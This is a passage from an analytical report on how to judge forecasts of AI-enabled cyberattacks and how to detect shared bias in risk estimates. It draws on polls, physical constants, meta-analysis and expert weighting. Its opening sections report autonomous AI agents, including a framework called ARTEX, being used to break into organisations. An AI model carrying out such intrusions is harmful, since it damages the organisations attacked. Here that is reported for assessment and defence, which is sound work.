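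The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) points out that the warning named no victims and gave no count. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported "numerous incidents" but didn't separate attempts from successful break-ins. Most of the published numbers came from companies that sell security. CrowdStrike reported that a China-based group had used ARTEX, one of the frameworks, against more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine of them. Microsoft described another group whose AI agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud systems and sometimes gained privileged access within three hours.

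Agencies in two countries and two large vendors described the same kind of tool, and breach reports rose in a third country. Together, this evidence makes it hard to believe that nothing changed, though none of these counts cleanly measures how much AI increased crime.

### How earlier claims fared

| Source and date | Claim | Position by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024 | AI will help attackers mainly with phishing and other deception | Doubtful |
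| NCSC, May 2025 | More intrusions, through existing techniques | Held |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | Holding in known attacks, in doubt in tests |
| Siegel and colleagues, 2025 | AI-using gangs account for 80.83% of ransomware incidents | Never measured |
| Sophos, 2026 | Evidence of entirely novel attack types is limited | Held |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | AI did most of the work in a spying campaign | Similar campaigns followed; the original remains unverified |
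| Critics of Anthropic, November 2025 | Agents can't carry out multi-step attacks without human help | Failed |
| Hughes and colleagues, 2026 | No major disruption of criminal hacking up to mid-2026 | Stands for that period |

The NCSC's record improved between its two forecasts. Its first, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, predicted that AI would help attackers most in deceiving people, and would give states minimal help in moving around a network after breaking in. But in Verizon's data, phishing's share of break-ins barely changed, while software flaws became the most common way in. (Phishing could still have grown in absolute terms if break-ins of every kind did.) And if Anthropic's account of the 2025 spying campaign is accurate, the forecast underestimated how much AI would help states move around inside networks. By May 2025, the NCSC expected the most significant development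 to be AI that helps find and exploit software flaws.

The NCSC both made the forecast about existing techniques and reported its outcome, which weakens the case for counting it as a success. CISA's alert supports the forecast, as it also described the same tactics used against the same weaknesses, only faster and against more targets. But the two agencies work closely together, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

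The forecast about full automation is harder to judge. In the known campaigns, people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks, as the NCSC had expected. But two models have now beaten the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the test contained no planted flaw. The NCSC responded on 1 December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC's 2025 forecast concerned the "development" of automated attacks, so it may already have failed if a laboratory test counts as development, but it still holds if only a real attack counts.

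Anthropic's report looks more credible than it did in November 2025, because by late 2026 governments and other companies were reporting campaigns much like the one it described. But attacks by other groups can't confirm the report's 80% to 90% figure, so the complaint about missing evidence still stands.

Hughes and colleagues described the past and did not forecast the autumn, so the rise doesn't refute them, but a prediction of continued calm based on their study would have been wrong. Their explanation that most offenders rely on ready-made tools held up better, since attacks spread after the release of one such tool, ARTEX, in July. Attackers took it up within weeks. ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but a search of web data up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed control panels for it, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels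 belonged to researchers and professional testers.

Events can't refute the 80.83% figure while the true share is unknown. The nearest official figure is for a different crime, investment scams. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI could confirm AI's involvement in $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to these scams in 2025, or about 7%. This is a low estimate, since many victims can't tell that a scammer used AI.

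### Claims that events can't settle

Many of the most prominent warnings had no number or date. On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that advanced AI would probably raise cyber risk over the coming months, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). The rise that the NCSC dates from September fits this warning well, but a rise half as large or ten times larger would have fit it too. The alliance therefore deserves credit for predicting the direction and rough timing of the rise, but not its size.

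Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, went further on 3 November, saying there was a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents (Martin 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). "Real prospect" is not one of the agency's fixed probability terms. Companies were finding many more flaws at the time, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws. Three weeks later, however, the agency said that a marked rise in attacks had begun in September. Incident reports may have arrived late, or the two statements may have concerned different things, since the attacks the agency described used old weaknesses. Either way, part of the rise that Horne seemed to be forecasting had probably already happened.

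A newer warning has a deadline but is very easy to fulfil. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) says that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. CISA had already listed infrastructure organisations among those affected in the United States. A single failed attempt in Britain would make the warning true, whereas a prediction of, say, five outages of more than a day by November 2028 could prove wrong.

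Even a precise warning can be hard to score if people act on it. Suppose that an attack has probability $p$ of causing serious disruption if defences stay as they are, and that the warning leads to new defences that would stop it with probability $d$. The chance of disruption is then

$$P = p(1-d)$$

With $p$ at 20% and $d$ at 80%, $P$ is 4%. Most likely nothing happens, and the 20% will look like an exaggeration even though it was correct. This could apply to the flaws that AI can now find. Horne said the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Attackers can't use those against anyone who has installed the fixes.

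Anyone whose prediction fails can make this argument, so it needs evidence that defences changed, and by enough to explain the failure. Forecasters can also prepare for this by giving separate estimates with and without new safeguards, as the biosecurity panel did. Only the estimate whose conditions came true can then be scored. The NCSC made its 2025 forecast about critical systems conditional on defences lagging or staying the same, but gave no estimate for what would happen if they improved.

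Warnings can also raise the count of the event they predict. An organisation that has just read about ARTEX is more likely to look for it, recognise it and report it. Some of the autumn's increase may therefore reflect better detection, and the figures published by the British and American agencies are not enough to rule this out. LEAP's forecast of cybercrime losses gives a number and a date, but it has the same weakness because it covers only reported losses.

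## Why do confidence intervals miss a tilt, and what detects it?

Few estimates of AI risk can be checked against events, so readers often judge an estimate by the range printed beside it. A 95% confidence interval shows roughly how far the estimate would move if the same people repeated the same study with a fresh sample. Even a large error doesn't widen the interval if every repeat would share it.

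### A shared tilt of five points

Suppose that 25 reports each estimate the percentage of attacks that involve AI, and that all their authors lean the same way. Report $i$ then gives

$$y_i = \theta + t + e_i$$

which again adds up truth, tilt and random error. In this invented example the tilt is 5 points and the random error has a standard deviation of 10. Each report prints a 95% interval of 19.6 points either side of its estimate, which allows for $e_i$ and nothing else.

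A single report's interval contains the true value whenever the report's random error is between −24.6 and +14.6 points, which happens about 92% of the time. That is so close to the stated 95% that someone checking reports one at a time would hardly notice a problem.

Averaging the 25 reports makes the interval far less likely to contain the truth. Random errors partly cancel, so their standard deviation falls from 10 to $10/\sqrt{25} = 2$, and the interval shrinks to 3.9 points either side. The tilt stays at 5 points. The interval now contains the truth only if the remaining random error lowers the average by between 1.1 and 8.9 points, which has a probability of about 29%.

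| Reports averaged | 95% interval | Chance that it contains the truth | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±19.6 | 92% | 11.2 |
| 4 | ±9.8 | 83% | 7.1 |
| 25 | ±3.9 | 29% | 5.4 |
| 100 | ±2.0 | 0.1% | 5.1 |

The last column is the root mean square error, $\sqrt{t^2 + s^2/n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the random error and $n$ is the number of reports. Averaging is still worth doing, because the average of 25 reports is about twice as accurate as a single one. But adding more reports can't bring the error below 5 points, even though the interval keeps shrinking.

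All this depends on the authors sharing a tilt. If 12 of them leaned 5 points high and 13 leaned 5 points low, the average would be nearly right.

The same arithmetic applies to a single large survey. Even if Semperis had drawn its ransomware victims at random, the margin of error of about two points around its 84% figure would not account for wrong guesses about whether attackers used AI. Surveying ten times as many victims would narrow the margin but would not correct those guesses.

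### Election polls

Pollsters learn the true answer within weeks, so their intervals can be checked, unlike most AI risk estimates. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The usual 95% confidence intervals contained the result for 88% of presidential polls, 74% of polls for governor and 73% of Senate polls. The typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what most of the published margins implied.

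Voters changing their minds can't explain much of this, since all the polls came from the last three weeks of a campaign and the error was no smaller in the final week than a month before the vote. Either each poll was noisier than its margin of error suggested, or the polls in an election shared an error. The team simulated unbiased polls with twice the normal random variance. Averages of the simulated polls were still much closer to the results than averages of the real ones, so extra noise alone couldn't explain the error. The team estimated the average shared error at 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races.

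Rival pollsters can easily make the same mistake. They have trouble reaching the same kinds of people and use similar rules to guess who will vote, so an unexpected turnout skews all their polls in the same direction. In 2016 nearly all of them showed Hillary Clinton ahead, and the New York Times gave her an 85% chance of winning the day before the election. Donald Trump beat the forecasts by only about two points, but the polls were wrong in the same direction in several key states, and he won.

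Readers can't simply double every published margin. Andrew Gelman, a co-author of the study, agreed in the comments under *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about it, that treating the factor of two as a general rule is problematic. Another commenter had pointed out that bias doesn't usually shrink as a sample grows. A small survey with a carefully drawn random sample often has less total error than a huge one that anyone can join, even though the smaller survey's published margin is wider.

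Polls are good evidence that competing organisations can share an error, but they don't show a tilt. Over all 608 elections, the errors centred on zero, with no lasting lean towards either party. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues would have been surprised to find one, because pollsters are highly motivated to notice and correct a lean. AI risk assessors have no equivalent of an election result to check their estimates against, so a vendor or a critic whose estimates were 10 points off in the same direction every year might never find out.

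### Physical constants

Physicists have little to gain from reporting a high or a low value for a constant of nature, yet their intervals have been too narrow as well. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, looked at 306 estimates of particle properties and found that 7% fell outside a 98% confidence interval, when only 2% should have. In seven other sets of measurements, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

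Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, wrote that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the error that either had calculated. Youden concluded that the calculated errors were as irrelevant to the real ones as a laboratory's tidiness. Each laboratory had calculated its error from repeated readings on its own equipment, and a badly calibrated instrument gives much the same wrong reading every time.

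Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, found the same thing in a much larger dataset of 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics, chemistry and toxicology. If errors followed a bell curve, fewer than one comparison in a million would differ by five standard deviations. Disagreements that large were up to 100,000 times as common, so in the worst cases they must have occurred in several comparisons in a hundred.

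These studies show that stated errors omit some of the real error, but not that the omitted part leans in a predictable direction. Youden's example is the easier case, because two laboratories with different faults will disagree, which shows that at least one of them is wrong. Measurements of the speed of light made between 1935 and 1941 agreed with one another but converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below the one accepted today, so comparing laboratories in 1941 would have been falsely reassuring. Agreement between AI risk assessors who read each other's reports could mislead in the same way.

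### Intervals around expert opinion

The Delphi panel's figure for catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks was 21.0%, with a 95% interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. Saeri and colleagues calculated the interval by bootstrapping, in which a computer draws many artificial panels at random from the real answers, with repeats allowed, and averages each one. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of those averages.

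The interval therefore reflects which experts were sampled. Suppose that people who join such panels put the chance 10 percentage points higher than equally qualified people who don't. Every artificial panel's estimate would include those 10 points, and the interval would be no wider. Saeri and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they note in a footnote that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

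The range can also give a false impression of agreement. If the average includes all 84 experts who rated this risk, an interval this wide implies that their answers had a standard deviation of about 29 points. With an average of 21%, that means many answers were close to zero and some were very high.

Asking each expert for a range captures more of the uncertainty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate, as ranges, how AI would change one attack scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. A simulation then drew values from each expert's ranges and combined them into a distribution for the total risk. The experts varied widely in how confident they were in judging their own uncertainty. They also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't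 go above 100%.

The combined distribution reflects the nine experts' stated doubts and their disagreements, but it can't reflect uncertainty about a belief that all nine held without doubt. The language models that stood in for experts in the same study gave narrower ranges than the humans, especially for more capable AI, and often predicted less uplift. Their narrower ranges don't make them more accurate, since simulated experts that run on the same model probably share its mistakes. One human expert then reviewed all the models' uplift estimates for implausible values. If that reviewer was too quick to find large increases implausible, the estimates would all be too low, and the intervals wouldn't show the error.

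LEAP, the monthly panel that found little difference between employers, measured both kinds of uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues fitted a distribution to each expert's low, middle and high estimates, pooled the distributions and divided the total variance in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i^2}_{\text{within forecasters}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\mu_i - \bar{\mu})^2}_{\text{between forecasters}}$$

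Here $\mu_i$ is the mean of expert $i$'s distribution, $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation and $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the means. Across all questions of this type, 49% of the variance came from experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and 51% from disagreement between experts.

Experts forecast the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. Their pooled distribution had a standard deviation of 22 points, and 53% of the variance was within forecasters. That works out to about 16 points of uncertainty for a typical expert and 15 points of spread between experts. An ordinary confidence interval for the average of 300 such forecasts would use only the spread between experts, divided by the square root of 300. It would extend less than two points either side of the average, which is far narrower than the typical expert's own uncertainty.

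The 51% includes every reason that two experts might differ, so it can't be read as a measure of bias. Splitting it further into disagreement between employers and disagreement among colleagues would isolate the part associated with institutional position. LEAP's group comparisons suggest that this part is small for questions about AI progress. Neither percentage would change if every expert's forecast were 5 points too high, because each $\mu_i$ and the average $\bar{\mu}$ would rise by the same 5 points.

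### House effects and the missing anchor

Polling analysts have a standard way to find differences that last. When several firms poll the same races, the average amount by which one firm differs from the others is its house effect. The same method would work for AI risk if several institutions answered the same set of questions. Source $j$'s answer to question $q$ is

$$y_{jq} = \theta_q + t_j + e_{jq}$$

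and its house effect is its tilt minus the average tilt of all the sources, $h_j = t_j - \bar{t}$. The data reveal $h_j$ but not $t_j$. If every true value were 5 points lower and every tilt 5 points higher, the published answers would be exactly the same, so no analysis of those answers could distinguish the two situations.

*Evidence of Systematic Bias in 2008 Presidential Polling (preliminary report)* (2008) faced this limit in the last weeks of the campaign. Nobody yet knew the true level of support, so the analysis could only compare pairs of polling organisations on days when both reported. If poll A leaned towards Obama relative to poll B, the polls could not show whether A leaned too far towards Obama or B too far towards McCain.

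If a vendor's answers to a shared set of questions average 40%, a developer's 25% and a university team's 10%, their house effects are +15, 0 and −15 points. The developer's zero means that its average matches the group's, not that its answers are neutral. If two more vendors that also average 40% join the group, the overall average rises from 25% to 31%. The first vendor's house effect then falls to +9 and the developer's to −6, although neither has changed an answer.

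An anchor, meaning a known outcome or a trusted measurement, removes the ambiguity. If a later forensic count put the true average at 20%, the vendor would be 20 points too high, the developer 5 too high and the university team 10 too low. *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (2016) uses election results as the anchor, which are needed to detect a bias shared by all pollsters in an election. It splits each poll's error into that shared bias, the pollster's own lasting bias, a trend that fades as election day approaches, and a remainder.

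If random error has a standard deviation of 10 points per answer, the method needs about 63 shared questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two sources. Vendors, developers and agencies seldom answer even one identically worded question.

A single house effect per source can also hide a tilt that changes direction. If developers overrate the danger of AI in general but underrate the danger of their next model, the two errors could cancel and give a house effect of zero. An analyst would need enough questions of each kind to estimate the two separately. Anchor questions that get settled soon, such as those about next year's test scores, also may not reveal the same tilt as questions about catastrophes.

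Analysts also choose which errors to count as bias and which as variance. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues left house effects, the lasting differences between polling firms, out of their model's bias term, so these differences ended up in the variance, where they look like noise. They point out that bias and variance can't be perfectly separated. An analyst who pools AI risk estimates without recording who made them will also treat lasting differences between forecasters as noise.

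### How large a gap a panel can detect

Take the Delphi panel's 9 experts from frontier AI companies and 102 from universities, and suppose that answers within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$SE = 20\sqrt{\frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{102}} \approx 7.0 \text{ points}$$

The true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 19.5 points, to give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% threshold. A real gap of 10 points would be significant only about 30% of the time. In those cases it would look bigger than it is, because with so few company experts an observed gap has to reach nearly 14 points to count as significant.

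The smallest detectable gap is actually larger, because each expert rated only some of the risks. Probably only about 3 frontier-company experts and 32 university experts rated weapons and cyberattacks, which would raise the detectable gap to about 34 points. It would be nearly 50 with the 29-point spread that the published interval implies. A panel whose average answer is 21% could hardly produce a gap that large, so we would learn almost nothing from finding no significant difference.

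Again assuming a spread of 20 points, reliably detecting a 10-point gap would take about 63 experts in each group, and a 5-point gap would take about 250. Frontier companies may not have 250 people who are qualified and allowed to answer. Combining each expert's answers on several risks would help a little, but not much if the same people give high estimates on every question.

### The same evidence with the source hidden

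To rule out differences in access to data as the cause of a house effect, researchers could collect several hundred incident files and delete the names of the organisations that supplied them. Analysts at vendors, developers, agencies and universities would then judge whether each incident was an AI-assisted attack, all using the same definition.

Hiding the source matters because analysts may trust their own side's evidence and discount a rival's. A variation would measure this effect by putting a vendor's name on a file for a randomly chosen half of the analysts and a university's name on it for the rest. In the closest published case, Anthropic and Verizon described mostly the same banned accounts, but Verizon knew where the data came from.

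The researchers could also stage some of the attacks themselves, half with AI and half without. They would then know the right answers and could see which group was wrong, as well as how far apart the groups were.

Getting the files would be the hard part, because victims want confidentiality and developers hold logs they can't easily share. Deleting a company's name may not hide which company it is, since an analyst who works with its logs every day will probably recognise the format. Analysts who know they are being compared with rivals may also take more care than they do at work, which would make the test understate the tilt in published reports.

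Detecting a tilt would also take many institutions, because analysts who work together share training, managers and assumptions. If their answers correlate at only 0.1, 50 analysts from one vendor provide about as much information on vendors in general as 8 or 9 analysts from different vendors. A study of two vendors and two universities could show that those four differ, but it would be weak evidence about vendors and universities as groups.

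### The results of other choices

A tilt can also enter through a series of defensible choices, as may have happened with the 71 teams that analysed the immigration data. An investigator can look for this by taking one institution's data and repeating the analysis with every reasonable combination of choices. An estimate of AI-assisted crime might depend on five decisions:

- whether the baseline is no AI or last year's free chatbots
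- whether AI that only translated an email counts
- whether failed attacks count
- whether uncertain cases go in or out
- which months to include

Five choices with two options each give 32 possible results. If the published figure is the second highest, the choices raised it, whatever the reasons for them.

One such finding means little, because some combination has to come second. A series of reports that always landed near the top would be more suspicious, especially if the institution had changed its definitions between reports. But a vendor that chose a broad definition years ago for a good reason, and kept it so that its figures stayed consistent, would also land near the top every time. The position therefore doesn't reveal a motive by itself, though it does show readers how much of the estimate comes from the definitions.

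The investigator has to decide which alternatives are reasonable, and the two sides in the immigration dispute disagreed about that. Listing the alternatives before seeing any results would help. The investigator also needs the underlying records, which vendors and developers seldom release. The comparison can't reveal the effect of a choice that nobody thought to vary, such as collecting data only from paying customers.

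### Results that never appeared

Honest reports can produce a tilt if some of them stay unpublished. Suppose that AI is involved in 20% of attacks, that each study has a random error of 10 points, and that companies publish only the studies that come out above 20%. The published estimates will average about 28%. Yet 95% of the published intervals will still contain the true value, because dropping the low results removes half of the intervals that contain it and half of those that miss it. An auditor could check the reports one by one and find nothing wrong.

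The set as a whole looks odd. Its estimates cluster just above 20% and thin out at higher values, with none below 20%. They also vary too little. Estimates with a random error of 10 points should have a standard deviation of about 10 points, but the published half would have one of only about 6.

Physicists have seen this second sign. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes the one exception Henrion and Fischhoff found to their rule that error bars are too small. Laboratories were measuring the ratio between the absolute ohm, a unit of electrical resistance, and the ohm as maintained by the American standards bureau. If all the calibrations were right, the ratio should be exactly one. Given the stated errors, the results had only a 1 in 200 chance of clustering as tightly around one as they did. The experimenters knew what result to expect and had somehow steered towards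 it.

For this test, an analyst divides each estimate's distance from the average by its stated error, squares the results and adds them up. For ten independent estimates with accurate stated errors, the total should be about 9 and would fall below 1.7 only about once in 200 times. Stated errors that are too large would also give a low total, so the test can't prove that anyone hid or adjusted a result. The ohm measurements stand out because the total was too high in every other set.

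AI risk reports are currently a poor fit for this kind of analysis, which needs a dozen or more estimates of the same quantity with accurate error ranges. Most vendor and developer reports give no range. Real differences can also make a set of estimates lopsided, for example if a few industries suffer far more AI-assisted attacks than the rest. And if every study is equally high because they all use the same broad definition, there will be no gap where the low results should be.

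### Statements against interest

Readers don't need data to check whether a claim serves its author's interest. A claim that goes against that interest deserves more weight, because the author would have less reason to make it if it weren't true.

Some invented numbers show how much more. Suppose that a vendor would publish an alarming report 90% of the time if the threat were serious and 60% of the time if it were mild. To a reader who starts out evenly divided, an alarming report raises the probability of a serious threat from 50% to 60%. A calm report lowers it to 20%:

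$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.2$$

The calm report is more informative than the alarming one because this vendor rarely publishes a calm report when the threat is serious. By this reasoning, readers should change their risk estimates more when a Proofpoint researcher calls talk of AI-enhanced attackers "marketing nonsense" than when a security company publishes another alarming survey.

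The calculation works only if the reader knows which conclusion would benefit the author. A developer's warning about its own model could be an admission or marketing. A careful company can also admit something small to gain trust for a larger claim. Anthropic's admission of Claude's mistakes in the spying campaign may have had that effect, intended or not.

Someone who speaks against an employer's interest has shown that money isn't the motive for the claim, but the claim can still be wrong. The person may have seen only part of the evidence, or may have held a strong view since before taking the job.

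## How can a reader or an institution correct for it?

Anyone who suspects that a vendor's estimate is too high can lower it, but it is hard to decide by how much. Medical statisticians face the same problem with flawed studies, and have a method that adjusts each estimate and allows for uncertainty about the adjustment. An institution that commissions estimates has more options, because it can choose who makes them, who pays for them and what the assessor must publish.

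### Giving each source a probable tilt

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, combined eight studies of an injection that stops pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood from producing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one of the studies was a randomised trial. The body that assesses treatments for Britain's health service had relied mainly on the two most relevant studies and set the others aside. Turner and colleagues object that this discards evidence on somewhat arbitrary grounds and treats what remains as perfect.

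They first wrote down the exact question they wanted to answer, then a short protocol for a flawless version of each study. *Internal bias* is the difference between the real study and its flawless version. *External bias* is the difference between what the flawless version would measure and what the reader wants to know. A ransomware survey has internal bias if victims wrongly guess that their attackers used AI, and external bias if it covers only successful attacks but the reader wants to know about all attacks.

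Four assessors then judged each bias in each study, marking a range that they thought was twice as likely to contain the true bias as to miss it. Suppose that source $i$ gives an estimate $y_i$ with standard error $s_i$, and that the assessors expect a tilt of $m_i$, give or take $u_i$. The combined estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - m_i)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2 + u_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

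Subtracting $m_i$ moves the estimate. Adding $u_i^2$ gives a doubtful source less weight and widens the final interval. The last term, $\tau^2$, is the disagreement between sources that the adjustment doesn't explain.

Before adjustment, the eight studies together suggested that the injection cut the odds of harmful antibodies by 72% (95% confidence interval 54% to 83%). After adjustment, the figure was 75% (44% to 89%). The estimate moved by about 10% on the scale the team used, while its variance nearly tripled. The injection still clearly worked, but the estimate of its effect was much less precise than it had first appeared.

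### Three estimates of the same quantity

Suppose three sources estimate the share of ransomware attacks that involve AI. A vendor says 40%, a developer 25% and an academic critic 8%. Converting each share $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, helps because an adjustment on this scale cannot produce a share below 0% or above 100%. The three estimates become −0.41, −1.10 and −2.44, each with a standard error of 0.3. Their plain average is −1.32, or 21%, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 27%.

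Suppose the vendor leans high by 0.5, the critic leans low by 0.3 and the developer has no known lean. A lean of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 1.65, so correcting for it lowers the vendor's estimate from 40% to 29%. The same correction raises the critic's from 8% to 10.5%. If each lean has a standard error of 0.6, the standard error of each estimate rises from 0.3 to $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.6^2} = 0.67$. The corrected average is 20%, with an interval of about 11% to 35%.

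The centre hardly moves because the three sources have equal weight, so only the average of the assumed tilts matters, and the vendor's mostly cancels the critic's. The interval more than doubles in width. Other assumptions give other answers:

| Assumed tilts (vendor, developer, critic) | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no doubt about it | 21% | 16% to 27% |
| +0.5, 0, −0.3 | 20% | 11% to 35% |
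| +1.0, 0, −0.3 | 18% | 9% to 31% |
| +0.5, 0, −1.0 | 24% | 13% to 40% |

Someone who distrusts vendors will choose the third row, and someone who distrusts critics will choose the fourth. The method requires them to state how much they distrust each source, but it can't determine who is right.

Even if we ignore tilt, the original interval of 16% to 27% was too narrow, because the three estimates are much further apart than standard errors of 0.3 would explain. A standard analysis that adds this unexplained disagreement, $\tau^2$, to the error gives about 8% to 46%. After the adjustment in the second row, the larger errors are enough to explain the differences between the sources, so $\tau^2$ falls to zero, as it did in the study of the injection. Turner and colleagues treat this as a sign that the adjustment has worked, but it's weak evidence that the assumed tilts are correct, since almost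 any estimates will agree if we make their errors large enough.

The adjustment doesn't remove a tilt that all three sources share. If all three used a definition that added a further 1.0 to their log-odds, the true share would be about 8%, and a reader couldn't tell from their figures. The calculation also assumes that the doubts about the three tilts are independent. If the sources all relied on the same incident database and the doubt of 0.6 was entirely shared, the interval would be 7% to 46%. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that biases are probably correlated across studies and that their own intervals are therefore too narrow.

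### Where the assumed tilts come from

In medicine, assessors can partly base their assumptions about bias on data. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* cites a study of 228 combined analyses, in which poor randomisation and a lack of blinding exaggerated treatment effects by about 10% on average. Nobody has a similar record for AI vendors or their critics, so the +0.5 in the example is a guess. Building such a record would require known outcomes to check their estimates against.

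Experienced assessors aren't especially good at such guesses. Turner, Rhodes and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases*, asked six experts in research methods to compare pairs of drug and treatment trials. A statistical model had found one trial in each pair more biased than the other. The experts called the two equally biased 68% of the time. When they did choose one, they agreed with the model 79% of the time about blinding but only 56% of the time about missing outcome data, where guessing at random would give 50%. The model's rankings were also estimates, so some of the disagreement may be due to the model's errors.

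When the size of a tilt is this uncertain, an analyst can use a range of possible tilts. *A robust Bayesian bias‐adjusted random effects model for consideration of uncertainty* (Raices Cruz, Troffaes and colleagues, 2022) proposes putting bounds on the bias, which gives a range of answers. The last three rows of the table are a crude version of this.

Often a decision-maker doesn't need to know the size of the tilt. *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis* describes how to calculate how large a bias would have to be to change a recommendation. Suppose that an agency would fund a new defence if AI was involved in more than 10% of ransomware attacks. Correcting for the vendor's tilt alone would lower the plain average from 21% to 10% only if the vendor's 40% were corrected to 4.5%, which is lower than even the critic's estimate. The agency can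 therefore fund the defence without settling how far vendors exaggerate. If its threshold were 20%, the decision would depend on small differences in the assumed tilts, and better data would be worth paying for.

The people who choose the tilts can also have an interest in the answer. For politically sensitive decisions, Turner and colleagues suggest having the interested parties approve the assessors in advance and publishing the assessors' judgements afterwards. A vendor who objected could then rerun the calculation with different tilts. Turner and colleagues consider four or five assessors enough. They report that each assessor took about two hours to judge one study, after one person had spent at least three hours preparing a checklist.

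### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's method avoids guessing tilts by testing the experts. Alongside the questions of interest, they answer about ten others from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For each question, an expert gives a low value that the truth should fall below only 5% of the time, a middle value, and a high value that the truth should exceed only 5% of the time. These values create four bands, which should contain the truth with probabilities $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. If $s$ is the set of proportions that actually fall in the bands over $n$ questions, the mismatch is

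$$2n \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

The expert's accuracy score is the approximate probability that someone with perfectly accurate ranges would show a mismatch at least as large as the expert's by chance. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how informative the ranges are, so experts can't get a high weight just by giving very wide ranges.

In an invented example, two experts each answer ten questions. For the first, five true values fall between the low and middle values and five between the middle and high values, which gives a score of 0.55. The second expert's estimates tend to be too high. Four true values fall below the low value, five between the low and middle values, and one between the middle and high values, which gives a score of about 0.002. If their ranges were equally informative, the organisers would give the first expert about 260 times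 the weight of the second, without needing to know who employed either of them.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested performance weighting on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 questions. They set the weights using 80% of the questions in each study and checked them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Cooke invented the method, so he has a stake in its success, but the data are public.

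Asking experts for ranges and combining them brought most of the improvement in single best guesses. When analysts averaged the experts' middle values, the typical error was 1.65 times as large as with performance weights. When they combined the full ranges with equal weights, it was about 1.13 times as large. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. The average of the experts' middle values was 533, but the middle of their combined ranges was close to 200. An institution that can't find good test questions can still ask experts for ranges and combine them with equal weights.

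Weighting experts can't remove an error they share. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, looked at where the truth fell within each expert's range. In a study of ice sheets, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. On some questions, nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction. Nane and Cooke also warn that a popular forecast score, the continuous ranked probability score, is insensitive to consistent bias. An institution looking for bias should therefore check the direction of the errors as well as the total score.

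For AI risk, the test questions would mostly be about the near future, such as next quarter's reported incidents, so weights based on them may be of little use for questions about catastrophes.

### Evaluators whom the company doesn't choose

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way assessors get hired and paid can matter more than who they are. Heavily polluting plants there had to submit a yearly environmental audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random:

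- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of honest work.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. The new rules cut false reports by about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and these same auditors reported more accurately under the new rules. Differences between auditors therefore can't explain the improvement, which makes this unusually clear evidence of an incentive effect. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't say which mattered most.

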